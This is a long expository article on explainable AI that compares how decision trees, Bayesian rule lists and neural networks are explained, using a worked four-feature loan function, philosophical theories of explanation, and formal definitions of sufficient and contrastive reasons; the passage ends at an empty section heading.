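# What counts as an explanation of a machine learning model, and how explanations are judged: decision trees, Bayesian rule lists and deep neural networks

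## What is there to explain in a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network?

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what a model does in terms people can understand. A machine learning model is a function that a training program works out from examples, rather than one a programmer writes by hand. Lenders use such models to score applicants, and some courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The people affected by the results often want reasons, as do those who build, buy and regulate the models.

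An explanation of a model may be a path through a tree, a rule with a probability, a list of scores for the inputs or an account of the model's inner mechanisms. Writers also define the terms differently. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) defines an explanation broadly, as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) reserves "explainability" for insight into the model and "interpretability" for insight into the data, a distinction many writers do not make. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found papers that declared their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas.

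### One function in three forms

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into a fixed set of classes, such as "will repay" and "will default", using the recorded properties of each case, called features. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) formally defines a classifier as a function that assigns a class to every point in the feature space, which is the set of all possible combinations of feature values. Classifiers of the same form make up a model class, such as decision trees, rule lists or neural networks. A single function can often take all three forms.

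Izza and colleagues use a function with four features, each either 0 or 1:

f = (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4)

One can read it as a lender's policy that approves anyone who has a steady income and low debts, or who owns a house and has a guarantor. Seven of the sixteen possible inputs give the output 1. The input (1,0,1,1) represents an applicant with a steady income, high debts, a house and a guarantor. Its output is 1 because the applicant has both a house and a guarantor.

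A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests. Each internal node tests one feature, each branch corresponds to a result of the test, and each end point, or leaf, holds a class. Izza and colleagues ran a standard tree-learning program on all sixteen inputs and obtained a tree with seven leaves:

```
x1 = 1?
  yes: x2 = 1?
    yes: output 1
    no:  x3 = 1?
      yes: x4 = 1?
        yes: output 1
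        no:  output 0
      no:  output 0
  no:  x3 = 1?
    yes: x4 = 1?
      yes: output 1
      no:  output 0
    no:  output 0
```

For (1,0,1,1), the path follows x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 to the output 1. As an explanation, this path repeats the whole input, including the high debts, which did not help the applicant.

The tests of x3 and x4 also appear twice in the tree. Pagallo named this the replication problem in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees* (1989). When a function is an "or" of several "and" groups, and each node may test only one feature, the tree must repeat a later group's tests on every branch where an earlier group has failed. Pagallo's solution was to let a node test a whole group at once.

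A rule list, also known as a decision list, does exactly that. It is an ordered series of if-then rules, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction:

```
if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 then 1
else if x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 then 1
else 0
```

For (1,0,1,1), the first rule fails and the second applies. The reader sees a reason with two conditions, but it also depends on the unstated fact that the first rule did not apply. Rivest (1987) proved in *Learning Decision Lists* that lists with at most k conditions per rule can express every function that trees of depth k can, as well as some that those trees cannot. The function f is an example for k = 2. Its list needs two conditions per rule, but no tree of depth two can compute it, because such a tree has at most three tests and f depends on four features.

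A Bayesian rule list attaches a probability to each rule instead of just a class. *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method, which searches for short lists that fit the data well, and illustrated it with the passengers of the Titanic. The first rule in the list gives adult men a 21% chance of survival, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true rate, given the model's assumptions) of 19% to 23%. The next rule gives third-class passengers 44%, the third gives first-class passengers 96%, and everyone else gets 88%. The rules apply in order, so the 44% is the figure for women and children in third class, because the first rule has already covered the men.

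A neural network computes its output with arithmetic. It consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common choice is relu, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers alone. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and a network with several of them is deep. Two hidden units in a single layer are enough for f:

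```
h1 = relu(x1 + x2 - 1)
h2 = relu(x3 + x4 - 1)
output 1 if h1 + h2 is at least 0.5, otherwise 0
```

With (1,0,1,1), h1 is relu(0), which is 0, and h2 is relu(1), which is 1. The sum is 1, which is over the threshold, so the output is 1. A reader sees a few sums. Someone who works through a few inputs will notice that h1 equals 1 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1, and that h2 equals 1 exactly when x3 and x4 are both 1. This pattern isn't explicit in the formulas, and it is easy to find only because the weights here were chosen by hand. Training does not guarantee weights that are this easy to interpret.

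### Four things one may ask about

The three models agree on every input, yet "why did this come out as 1?" gets a different answer from each, partly because the question is ambiguous. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, trace much of the confusion in XAI to researchers who do not say what they want to explain, which could be the model's prediction, an element inside the model, or the real outcome that the model is meant to predict. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) also distinguishes the training procedure, which turns data into a model, from the prediction procedure, which turns an input into an output. So one may ask about a single output, the whole model, why training produced that model, or the real outcome.

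Explaining one output of a model is different from explaining the whole model, why training produced it, or the facts in the world behind its predictions. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, a rule-learning method learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. If a patient with asthma gets a low risk score, the explanation of that output is that her record mentions asthma and the asthma rule applied. An explanation of the whole model would have to cover all the other rules too, for every kind of patient. Training produced the asthma rule because, in the data, asthmatics with pneumonia died less often than other patients. Hospitals usually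 sent them straight to intensive care, and the care worked well. The truth is close to the reverse of the rule, since asthmatics with pneumonia are in much greater danger if nobody admits them.

A correct answer to one of these questions can therefore be badly wrong as an answer to another. "She is at low risk because she has asthma" is true of the model, but the patient could die if a doctor took it as medical fact. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) argue more generally in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* that evidence for an explanation of a model concerns only the model's behaviour, so a model can be explainable and still wrong.

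The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (a simpler model that adds up weighted features), on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk. The team nevertheless decided not to use them on patients. They assumed that the networks had picked up the asthma pattern too, and they knew several ways to repair that. Their worry was about patterns nobody had spotted. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive care, and the networks had learned to send them home. No explanation of a single asthmatic's score would have settled that, because it was a question about the whole model. (Whether giving up accuracy for readability is a good bargain in general remains in dispute.)

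Training can also shape an explanation in ways that have nothing to do with the function. The tree for f begins with x1, although all four features play interchangeable roles in f. A learning program that ranks the features by how much information they carry therefore has to break a four-way tie. Had it chosen x3, the resulting tree could have computed the same function while testing only x3 and x4 for (1,0,1,1), giving the applicant a shorter reason for the same decision.

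### Local and global, built in and added afterwards

A local explanation accounts for one prediction, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over all inputs. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* writes these as e(f(x)) and e(f) respectively, where f is the model, x is an input and e is the explanation method. The path for (1,0,1,1) is a local explanation, and the complete rule list is a global one.

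A statement that is true of a model at one input can be false at a similar input. For (1,0,1,1), changing x2 makes no difference to the output, but for (1,0,0,1), which differs in one feature, setting x2 to 1 changes the output from 0 to 1. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) cautions that an explanation generated for one data point may not hold beyond it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that a function can have useful local post hoc explanations at every point only if it is already simple.

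An inherently interpretable model is meant to be read as its own explanation, so e and f in the notation above are the same. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. Trees and rule lists usually count as inherently interpretable, while deep networks are usually explained post hoc, though a post hoc method can also be applied to a tree.

Several kinds of explanation are on offer, and (1,0,1,1) is enough to tell them apart:

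- A sufficient reason is a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. Here x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 will do, and this reason is minimal, because neither value can be dropped.
- A contrastive explanation is a set of features whose change can alter the prediction. Changing x3 alone turns the output into 0.
- A feature attribution gives each feature a number that is meant to state its contribution to the output, for instance one half each to x3 and x4 and nothing to x1 and x2.
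- A surrogate is a simpler model that someone fits to imitate another model and then reads in its place. The rule list could serve as a surrogate for the network, and an unusually good one, since the two agree on all sixteen inputs.
- A circuit is a part of a network's computation that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour, such as the route from x3 and x4 through h2 to the output.

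An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model does, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and a second explained them in words. The second model was trained to match explanations that human players had given, so its output could sound right without describing how the first model chose. Freiesleben and König similarly distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. They object to methods that win approval by showing people what they already find intuitive.

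### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton argues that how trees, rule lists and neural networks rank on interpretability depends on what one means by the word. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote that on interpretability "trees rate an A+", and many people would still put trees and rule lists at the top and networks at the bottom. Lipton uses "transparency" for an understanding of how a model works, as opposed to post hoc information about it, and divides it into three kinds.

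Simulatability is transparency of the whole model, meaning how well a person can work through the calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. Decomposability is transparency of the parts, where every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The network for f is decomposable, since each hidden unit detects one complete pair. Decomposability fails when the features are obscure, and Lipton warns that even a weight that seems meaningful can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age or infancy. Algorithmic transparency is transparency of the training procedure. Training a linear model, which adds up weighted features, provably reaches a unique solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep learning, and added that human beings have none of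 the three kinds of transparency.

Simulatability can depend on the size of the whole model or on the work needed for one prediction, and the two can grow at very different rates. If we extend f from two pairs of features to ten, a tree built on the same plan has 2,047 leaves, although its longest path has only 20 tests. Hardly anyone could keep the whole tree in mind, though anyone can follow one applicant's path through it. The rule list for the same function has ten rules and a default, and the network has ten hidden units and 30 connections. Lipton claims that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists may be less transparent than compact networks, and for this function he is clearly right about the tree.

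The network in this example is easier to explain because its wiring follows the structure of the function. Merry and colleagues consider a network that also has only four inputs, but has two hidden layers of sixteen units, with every unit connected to all the units in the next layer. It has 336 connections and more than a googol of possible subsets of them, and nothing in the wiring suggests which subsets do a meaningful job. They find a similar problem with linear models, which are supposed to be readable. In a linear model with 10,000 features, each weight is easy to explain, but "they all add up" explains little about the whole model. How easily a model can be explained seems to depend at least as much on its size and wiring as on its class.

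Lipton's scheme is still in use, though not always with his meanings. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, sorted the models in a large benchmark by his three kinds, but took algorithmic transparency to mean that the route from input to output is open to scrutiny, whereas Lipton had applied the term to the training procedure. They counted decision trees as simulatable and kept them so by limiting depth to at most six tests, or fewer when the data have few features. For four features, their formula allows three tests, one fewer than any tree for f needs. They did not rank the model classes by interpretability because, they said, there is no objective way to compare it across classes.

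## What do philosophers mean by an explanation?

Philosophers of science have tried for decades to say what separates an explanation from a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which can describe a species accurately without explaining anything about it. Most philosophers' accounts concern questions about nature, such as why a flagpole's shadow has a certain length, but we can also apply them to a lender's model. Depending on the account, a good answer to "why did the model output 1?" may be a rule that entails the output, a trace of the calculation, or a statement of what would have changed the result.

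### Deduction and probability

The modern debate began with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's deductive-nomological model of 1948 ("nomological" roughly means "lawful"). In their view, an explanation is a valid deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which must be a law of nature without which the argument would be invalid. Newton's laws, together with the masses, positions and velocities of Mars and the sun, explain where Mars will be next year. Someone who knows the premises can expect the outcome.

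A rule that entails the output would count as an explanation on this account. For example, the applicant (1,0,1,1) has a steady income, high debts, a house and a guarantor. The lender's model approves everyone with a house and a guarantor, so it approves her. This rule is the law-like premise, and it is a sufficient reason.

Two well-known kinds of counterexample show that a valid deduction isn't enough for an explanation. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can also deduce the height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. The same problem arises with the lender's model, which approves applicants with high debts only if they have both a house and a guarantor. If we know that it approved an applicant with high debts, we can deduce that she owns a house, but her approval doesn't explain why she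 owns it.

The other problem is irrelevance. In Wesley Salmon's example, no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, and so he does not get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are irrelevant. The tree's path for (1,0,1,1) has the same flaw because it includes the high debts. Asking for a minimal sufficient reason removes the debts, and would remove the pills too, because being male is enough to rule out pregnancy. Minimality does not solve the flagpole problem, which definitions of a sufficient reason avoid by stipulating that only inputs may serve as reasons and only outputs need explaining.

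Hempel held that a law that gives only probabilities explains a single event if it makes that event highly probable. By this standard, the Titanic rule list, which gives adult men a 21% chance of survival, can explain why one man died but not why another lived. Salmon did not require a high probability. To explain an event under his statistical relevance model, we give the overall rate, divide the population into groups with different rates until further division would not change the rates, and identify the group the case belongs to. The same figures then explain one man's survival and another's death equally well. A Bayesian rule list has much the same form, although its groups may need further division.

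The usual objection is that different causal structures can produce the same statistics. If B causes both A and C, the three can show the same pattern of dependence as when A causes B and B causes C. In the pneumonia data, asthma was statistically relevant to survival, but the death rates alone did not show that intensive care was responsible.

### Mechanisms and unification

Salmon later gave up on purely statistical accounts. In his causal-mechanical model, an explanation traces the physical processes and interactions that led to an event. A causal process can carry a mark. For example, a scuffed baseball stays scuffed as it flies, whereas a dent in a moving shadow disappears unless someone keeps making it. Two processes interact when they meet and change each other, as when two cars collide.

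For a neural network, this suggests describing its inner workings, such as the route from x3 and x4 through h2 to the output. Christopher Hitchcock's objection to Salmon also applies here. A billiard ball carries chalk from the cue as well as momentum. Only the momentum matters to where the next ball goes, but we can't learn that from the idea of a causal process alone. Similarly, the network passes the value of x1 to h1 and the value of x3 to h2. A complete trace would record both, though x1 makes no difference to this applicant's result.

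A complete trace can also fail to show which details matter. Someone who explained the pressure of a gas by following every molecule would miss that a vast number of other molecular paths would have produced the same pressure. Similarly, a reader given a list of every multiplication in a network would not learn from it which numbers could have been different without affecting the answer.

Since the 1990s, philosophers known as the new mechanists have developed the approach for the life sciences, where strict laws are scarce. They explain a phenomenon by describing the parts that produce it, how those parts are organised and what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), they disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver regards the original Hodgkin-Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch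 of a mechanism, because it left out how channels in the cell membrane open and close. His critics reply that leaving out detail sometimes improves an explanation.

Philip Kitcher argued that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument, used again and again. In this unificationist account, a pattern is better the more tightly it restricts the arguments that fit it. Kitcher used the account to show why a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. We already explain the sizes of objects by how they came about, so adding a pattern that derives sizes from shadows would give us no new facts. If the shadow pattern replaced the old one, we could derive fewer sizes, because many objects cast no useful shadow.

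Kitcher's account favours global explanations. It also gives a reason to prefer the rule list for f to the tree, because the tree needs more patterns to cover the same inputs. But economy does not reliably identify the right direction of explanation. Eric Barnes pointed out that Newtonian mechanics lets us derive the planets' present motions from their future ones as economically as their future motions from their present ones, yet most people think only the derivation from present to future is explanatory. Similarly, a compact rule list might summarise a network's outputs very well without describing how the network produces them.

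### What if things had been different?

James Woodward's interventionist account (2003) deals with relevance more directly. Woodward holds that C causes E if some intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C. An explanation must let us derive both what happened and how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. If Jones stopped taking the pills, he still would not get pregnant, so the pills do not explain why he isn't pregnant. Woodward does not require explanations to cite laws of nature. Hooke's law fails once someone stretches a spring too far, but within its range it correctly describes how the force would change.

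Counterfactual explanations, such as the statement that (1,0,1,1) would have got a 0 without the house, fit naturally into this account. Woodward counts an explanation as deeper when it answers more questions about what the outcome would have been if things had been different. The full rule list answers these questions for every input, so it is deeper than a single counterfactual.

A sufficient reason and a counterfactual can give different impressions of the same decision. An applicant with all four advantages, (1,1,1,1), has two minimal sufficient reasons, each a pair of features, but changing any single feature would not change the decision. Anyone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. The applicant would be refused the loan only if she lost at least one feature from each pair.

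It also matters whether one intervenes on the model's input or on the world. For example, a model might reject an applicant whose only advantage is low debts, but approve her if she also had a steady income. If she has to borrow for a car to take a job, her debts go up and the model still rejects her. The counterfactual is true of the model but could be useless as advice. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez criticises many counterfactual methods for assuming that features do not affect one another.

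Critics of Woodward, including Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, object that his standard always favours the most detailed explanation, since more detail answers more what-if questions. A complete description of a network's weights would then rank above any readable rule. Woodward has replied, but the difficulty is real, because a person may be able to answer far fewer questions with an explanation than it can answer in principle.

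### Whose question is it?

Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic account (1980) starts with the person asking for an explanation. A why-question has the form "why this rather than that?", and the alternatives make up its contrast class. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean "Why is this one warped rather than that one?" or "Why is it warped rather than straight, as it was yesterday?" The context also determines what sort of answer is relevant, such as a cause or a function.

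On this account, the right form of explanation for a model depends on the question being asked. If we ask why the lender approved applicant (1,0,1,1) rather than refusing her, the answer includes both the house and the guarantor. If we ask why it approved her but refused (1,0,0,1), the answer includes only the house, because both applicants have a guarantor.

Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen set no limits on what may count as relevant. One could invent a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules this out. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, accepted science mostly determines what counts as relevant, and the account offers little help when scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something. The contrast class identifies the question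 to be answered, but we need something more to judge whether a proposed answer is right.

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an influential review of research in philosophy and the social sciences, drew AI researchers' attention to the audience of an explanation. Miller concluded that everyday explanations are contrastive: people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Explanations are also selected, because people choose one or two causes from many, and their choice is biased. Finally, explanations are social, because they are part of a conversation in which the speaker fits the explanation to what the listener seems to know. Miller added that people generally find causes more satisfying than probabilities.

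These findings are about which explanations people ask for and accept, and people can accept bad ones. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, also denies that all explanations are contrastive. If a model is simple enough, a description of its whole function can answer "why did I get this result?" without comparing the result to an alternative. Asking for a contrast can even hide a more important question. An applicant who asks which changes to an application would reverse the decision takes the model for granted, but may have good grounds to ask why the lender used that model at all.

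Páez points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that "why p rather than q?" is about what happened, whereas "what would have brought about q?" is about a hypothetical. XAI researchers often use "contrastive explanation" for both, though a list of features to change answers only the second question.

### Are neural networks already explainable?

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, think that the XAI literature has largely recreated existing ideas about explanation. They argue that Hempel's two models, Salmon's causal-mechanical model and the new mechanists' account all apply without modification to neural networks. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast tissue density from mammograms. In clinical use, it agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time across four categories. To explain one of its classifications,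 they would deduce it from all the weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that selects the most probable class.

Nobody could take in such a list, but in their view it is still an explanation, just as a deduction with millions of premises is still a deduction and a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism. They call this the indefeasibility of explanation. Understanding requires both an explanation and something from the person, such as the ability to grasp it. So when a network must be more complex to be accurate, it becomes harder to understand but no less explainable.

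Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean making an explanation easier to understand. Interpretation produces a second explanation, which may cover fewer cases or only approximate the original. For example, if a network computes the absolute value of a number, "the output equals the input" is a local interpretation that holds for positive inputs. In the small network for f, "h2 detects applicants with both a house and a guarantor" is an interpretation of the formula for h2, which is part of the original explanation.

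Páez replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that we can always give a true account, in words or mathematics, that meets the standards of the philosophers they cite. Hempel did not allow a law to be shorthand for a finite list of particular facts, and a list of one network's weights is a list of that kind. Salmon's processes are physical, while a network passes numbers from unit to unit. The computer running the network is physical, but Páez doubts that anyone could match its electrical events to the network's calculations.

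His further claim that nobody can verify a network's weights is much less convincing. His reason is that many different weight settings can perform equally well. That makes it hard to work out the weights from the training data or the outputs, but anyone who has the model can look them up. In his earlier paper, Páez also argued that chance plays a part in deep networks. It does in training, but his later chapter accepts that a trained network does not behave randomly.

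The objections about laws and physical processes are sound against Hempel's and Salmon's accounts, but they do not rule out a Woodward-style explanation. If we set h2 to 0 in the network for f and change nothing else, the output for (1,0,1,1) drops from 1 to 0. This shows that the output for that input depends on h2, without appealing to a law of nature or a physical process. Páez thinks Woodward's approach would have been the more natural choice. Erasmus and colleagues passed over it because it makes depth part of the standard for an explanation, and they want to keep explainability separate from how good an explanation is.

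Räz's simpler objection is that fitting Hempel's model proves little, because bad explanations fit it too. Erasmus and colleagues largely concede this, since they accept that adding an irrelevant premise to a deductive explanation makes it worse but leaves it an explanation. Calling a model "explainable" is then very weak praise. If a law required lenders to explain their decisions, a lender could comply by sending each rejected applicant a file of the model's weights.

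### Must an explanation be true?

Hempel required the premises of an explanation to be true. Otherwise the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things release a special substance, would count as an explanation of fire. Páez argues that XAI should give up this requirement and aim for understanding instead. Science often makes progress with models that are strictly false. An engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed by using Newtonian physics, and a subway map helps passengers because it distorts the distances. Páez says a model only needs to be "true enough" for its purpose, a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

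Páez applies his account mainly to surrogate models. They may let people use, repair or challenge the original model, even though they are not true descriptions of it. In the later chapter, he treats such practical success as the mark of understanding. A person who understands a system can say what would happen if something changed.

Suppose someone replaces f with a surrogate, the rule "approve only applicants who have both a house and a guarantor". The surrogate agrees with f on thirteen of the sixteen inputs. For the applicant (1,0,1,1), it gives the right output and correctly predicts the effect of changing any one of her features. But if she sells the house and pays off her debts, the surrogate predicts a refusal, while f approves her for her steady income and low debts.

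The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that a falsehood in an explanation is harmless if it concerns only things that make no difference to the outcome (Will Fleisher similarly defends XAI methods as idealisations). This explains why the surrogate works so well at first, because this applicant's income and debts make no difference as long as she keeps the house and the guarantor. But an explanation that contains falsehoods must still get some things right. If understanding consists in answering what-if questions, the surrogate has to answer correctly the ones its users will ask, even if it gets others wrong.

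Räz requires an explanation to be both true and understandable, and accepts that these requirements conflict. The complete history of an output, including the model, the training procedure and the data, would be true, but he does not count it as an explanation because nobody could grasp it. Here he contradicts Erasmus and colleagues. To make the history graspable, someone has to simplify it, and each simplification gives up some truth. So he sees two threats to the objectivity of explanations: their success may come to depend on what a particular listener finds satisfying, and the simplifications may go too far. He thinks we cannot fully avoid either threat, but can at least label simplifications as such. He notes that later work often drops these labels.

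Räz is also a pluralist. People want to explain different parts of machine learning, such as an output, a model or the success of training, and they can use different parts to explain them. He doubts that one theory will cover all of this, but hopes for a limited set of reasonable questions, each with acceptable kinds of answer. Without such a limit, pluralism would be open to the astral influence objection.

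Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that the outputs of XAI methods, or the explanations that scientists build from them, should be testable in the way that scientific explanations are. They use scurvy to show why explanation matters. The naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, but the remedy kept failing for more than a hundred years because people boiled the juice or stored it in copper, and nobody knew why that mattered. The discovery of vitamin C explained the failures and led to a cheap synthetic treatment.

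Boge and Mosig distinguish between explaining a model and using the model to help explain the world. Particle physicists, for example, suspected that a network had worked out certain physical quantities from raw data. When they removed the information about those quantities from the data, the network's performance collapsed. This was good evidence that the network had used that information, but it didn't show how the network stored or processed it.

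Requiring explanations to be testable raises difficulties for all the other positions. Páez would test whether people can use an explanation successfully, but people can do well with a surrogate until they meet a case it gets wrong, so someone also has to check the surrogate against the model. A list of weights would easily pass a check of its accuracy, but passing would not make it any more useful to an applicant.

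To test whether a factor matters, we also have to change it. In a philosophers' variant of the birth control example, a witch hexes salt with her wand. The hexed salt dissolves every time it is put in water, so any number of trials with it will seem to confirm that the hex matters. One trial with ordinary salt is enough to show that it doesn't. The same applies to the tree's path for (1,0,1,1), where we can find out that the debts had nothing to do with the loan only by lowering them.

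## Can one definition of explanation cover every classifier?

Lowering one applicant's debts tests one feature at one input. The function f has only sixteen inputs, so we could run every such test and record the results. Researchers in formal explainability, a branch of XAI that uses logic, define explanations as statements about such a complete record. Their definitions refer only to which inputs give which outputs, so they apply to any classifier.

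### Definitions that need only inputs and outputs

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that lets a machine accept or reject papers. The editor could explain a rejection to an author in three ways. He could give the minimum change that would have led to acceptance, such as a better motivation and two fewer formulas. He could give a sufficient reason, such as that the machine rejects any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 point, whatever else is in it. Or he could give a proportion of inputs, such as that the machine accepts only one in twenty papers that cite nothing from the journal.

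For an input v, the definitions of a sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation differ mainly in the words "every" and "some":

```
S is a sufficient reason for v if
  f(z) = f(v) for every input z that agrees with v on the features in S

C is a contrastive explanation for v if
  f(z) differs from f(v) for some input z that agrees with v
  on the features outside C
```

Either kind is minimal if no feature can be dropped from it. For the applicant (1,0,1,1), x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 together form the only minimal sufficient reason. The input (1,0,0,1) differs from hers only in x3 and gives 0, so every sufficient reason must include x3. The same is true of x4, because (1,0,1,0) differs from hers only in x4 and also gives 0.

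Those two inputs also make {x3} and {x4} contrastive explanations. They are the only minimal ones, since changing x1, x2 or both cannot alter the output while x3 and x4 stay at 1. The minimum change required is the smallest number of features whose values must change to alter the output. It is one for this applicant and two for (1,1,1,1).

To count completions, we fix some features and count how many ways of filling in the rest give the output 1. If we fix only x3 = 1, there are eight completions. The four with x4 = 1 are positive, and so is (1,1,1,0), which makes five. If the other features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, an applicant with a house therefore has a 62.5% chance of approval.

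Global versions of these explanations don't refer to a particular applicant. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, define a global abductive explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees a given output, and a global contrastive explanation as a set that rules it out. For the output 1, f has two minimal global abductive explanations, which are the conditions of the two rules in the rule list. It has four minimal global contrastive explanations for that output, each of which sets one feature from each pair to 0.

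Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use "global sufficient reason" differently, to mean a set of features that is a sufficient reason at every input. For f, this set must contain all four features, because each one affects the output at some input. The set correctly identifies which features f ever uses, but it doesn't show how they combine.

### Why each kind of explanation determines the other

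Sufficient reasons answer "why?" and contrastive explanations answer "why not something else?". *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved that anyone who has all the minimal explanations of one kind can work out all those of the other. The link between the two kinds is the hitting set, a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection.

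Every sufficient reason S hits every contrastive explanation C for the same input, meaning that they share at least one feature. If they shared none, we could alter the output by changing features in C while keeping the value of every feature in S, so S would not be sufficient.

Now suppose that S hits every contrastive explanation but is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with v on S but has a different output. The features on which that input differs from v form a contrastive explanation that S does not hit, which contradicts the assumption. So the sufficient reasons are exactly the sets that hit every contrastive explanation, and the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets. Likewise, any set C that hits every sufficient reason must be contrastive, because otherwise the features outside C would be a sufficient reason that C misses.

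For (1,0,1,1), the only minimal set that hits both {x3} and {x4} is {x3, x4}. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) gives a less obvious example, in which a college admissions classifier rejects an applicant and there are two minimal sufficient reasons for the decision. One is a low SAT score, a medium grade average and a failed interview, and the other is a failed essay and a failed interview. Each minimal contrastive explanation must hit both reasons, so the possibilities are the interview alone, the SAT score with the essay, and the grade average with the essay.

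Ignatiev and colleagues derived the theorem from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. They combine the applicant's feature values with the false claim that the model gives some other output, which produces a contradiction. A sufficient reason is a minimal group of values that still produces the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal group whose removal resolves it. This let them adapt existing algorithms for contradictory formulas to list both kinds of explanation.

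The two kinds still offer different guarantees, because a sufficient reason holds whatever happens to the other features, while a contrastive explanation assumes that they stay the same. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore define a counterfactual explanation that also lists which features must stay the same to guarantee the new output. For (1,0,1,1), the explanation would be that she would be refused without the house as long as her debts stayed high. Her debts, which played no part in her approval, would be part of the reason for the refusal. In tests on neural networks and on models that combine many trees, the new explanations generally needed no more changes than those from popular methods that offer only a single alternative input.

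### The same reasons for a tree, a list and a network

The tree, the rule list and the network for f agree on all sixteen inputs, so they have the same sufficient reasons, contrastive explanations and completion counts. Researchers in this field intend that result. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, define a classifier as a Boolean function, one whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. To explain a probabilistic model, they first convert it into a logical circuit that makes the same decision on every input.

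This common standard can supply a reason where a model's own form gives a poor one. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) applies it to a rule list for recognising dolphins:

```
if it has gills then not a dolphin
else if it has many teeth then a dolphin
else if its length is 4 then not a dolphin
else a dolphin
```

An animal with no gills, few teeth, a beak and a length of 5 reaches the last line, which has no conditions that could serve as a reason. The minimal sufficient reason for classifying it as "dolphin" is that it has no gills and its length is 5. The number of teeth doesn't matter, because the same animal with many teeth would also be classified as "dolphin".

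However, the definitions leave out how the model produces its output. A network that only stored the sixteen answers would have the same explanations as the network with h1 and h2. Anyone who thinks, as Salmon and the new mechanists do, that explaining means describing a process will find this unsatisfactory. For an applicant, though, the omission is mostly an advantage, because the reason for her approval would still be correct if the lender replaced its network with a tree that computed the same function.

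*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) also applies the definition inside a model, looking for sufficient conditions on a network's internal values instead of its inputs. In the network for f, h2 = 1 is enough for the output 1, whatever h1 is. This explanation is specific to that network, and a tree for f has no h2.

The guarantee also covers only the class, a point *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) makes about models that report a confidence as well as a class. In the network for f, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1 guarantee that the sum h1 + h2 passes the threshold, but they don't determine the sum, which is 1 for (1,0,1,1) and 2 for (1,1,1,1). If a lender used the sum to set the interest rate, the sufficient reason for the approval would not explain the rate.

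### Reasons that are too long

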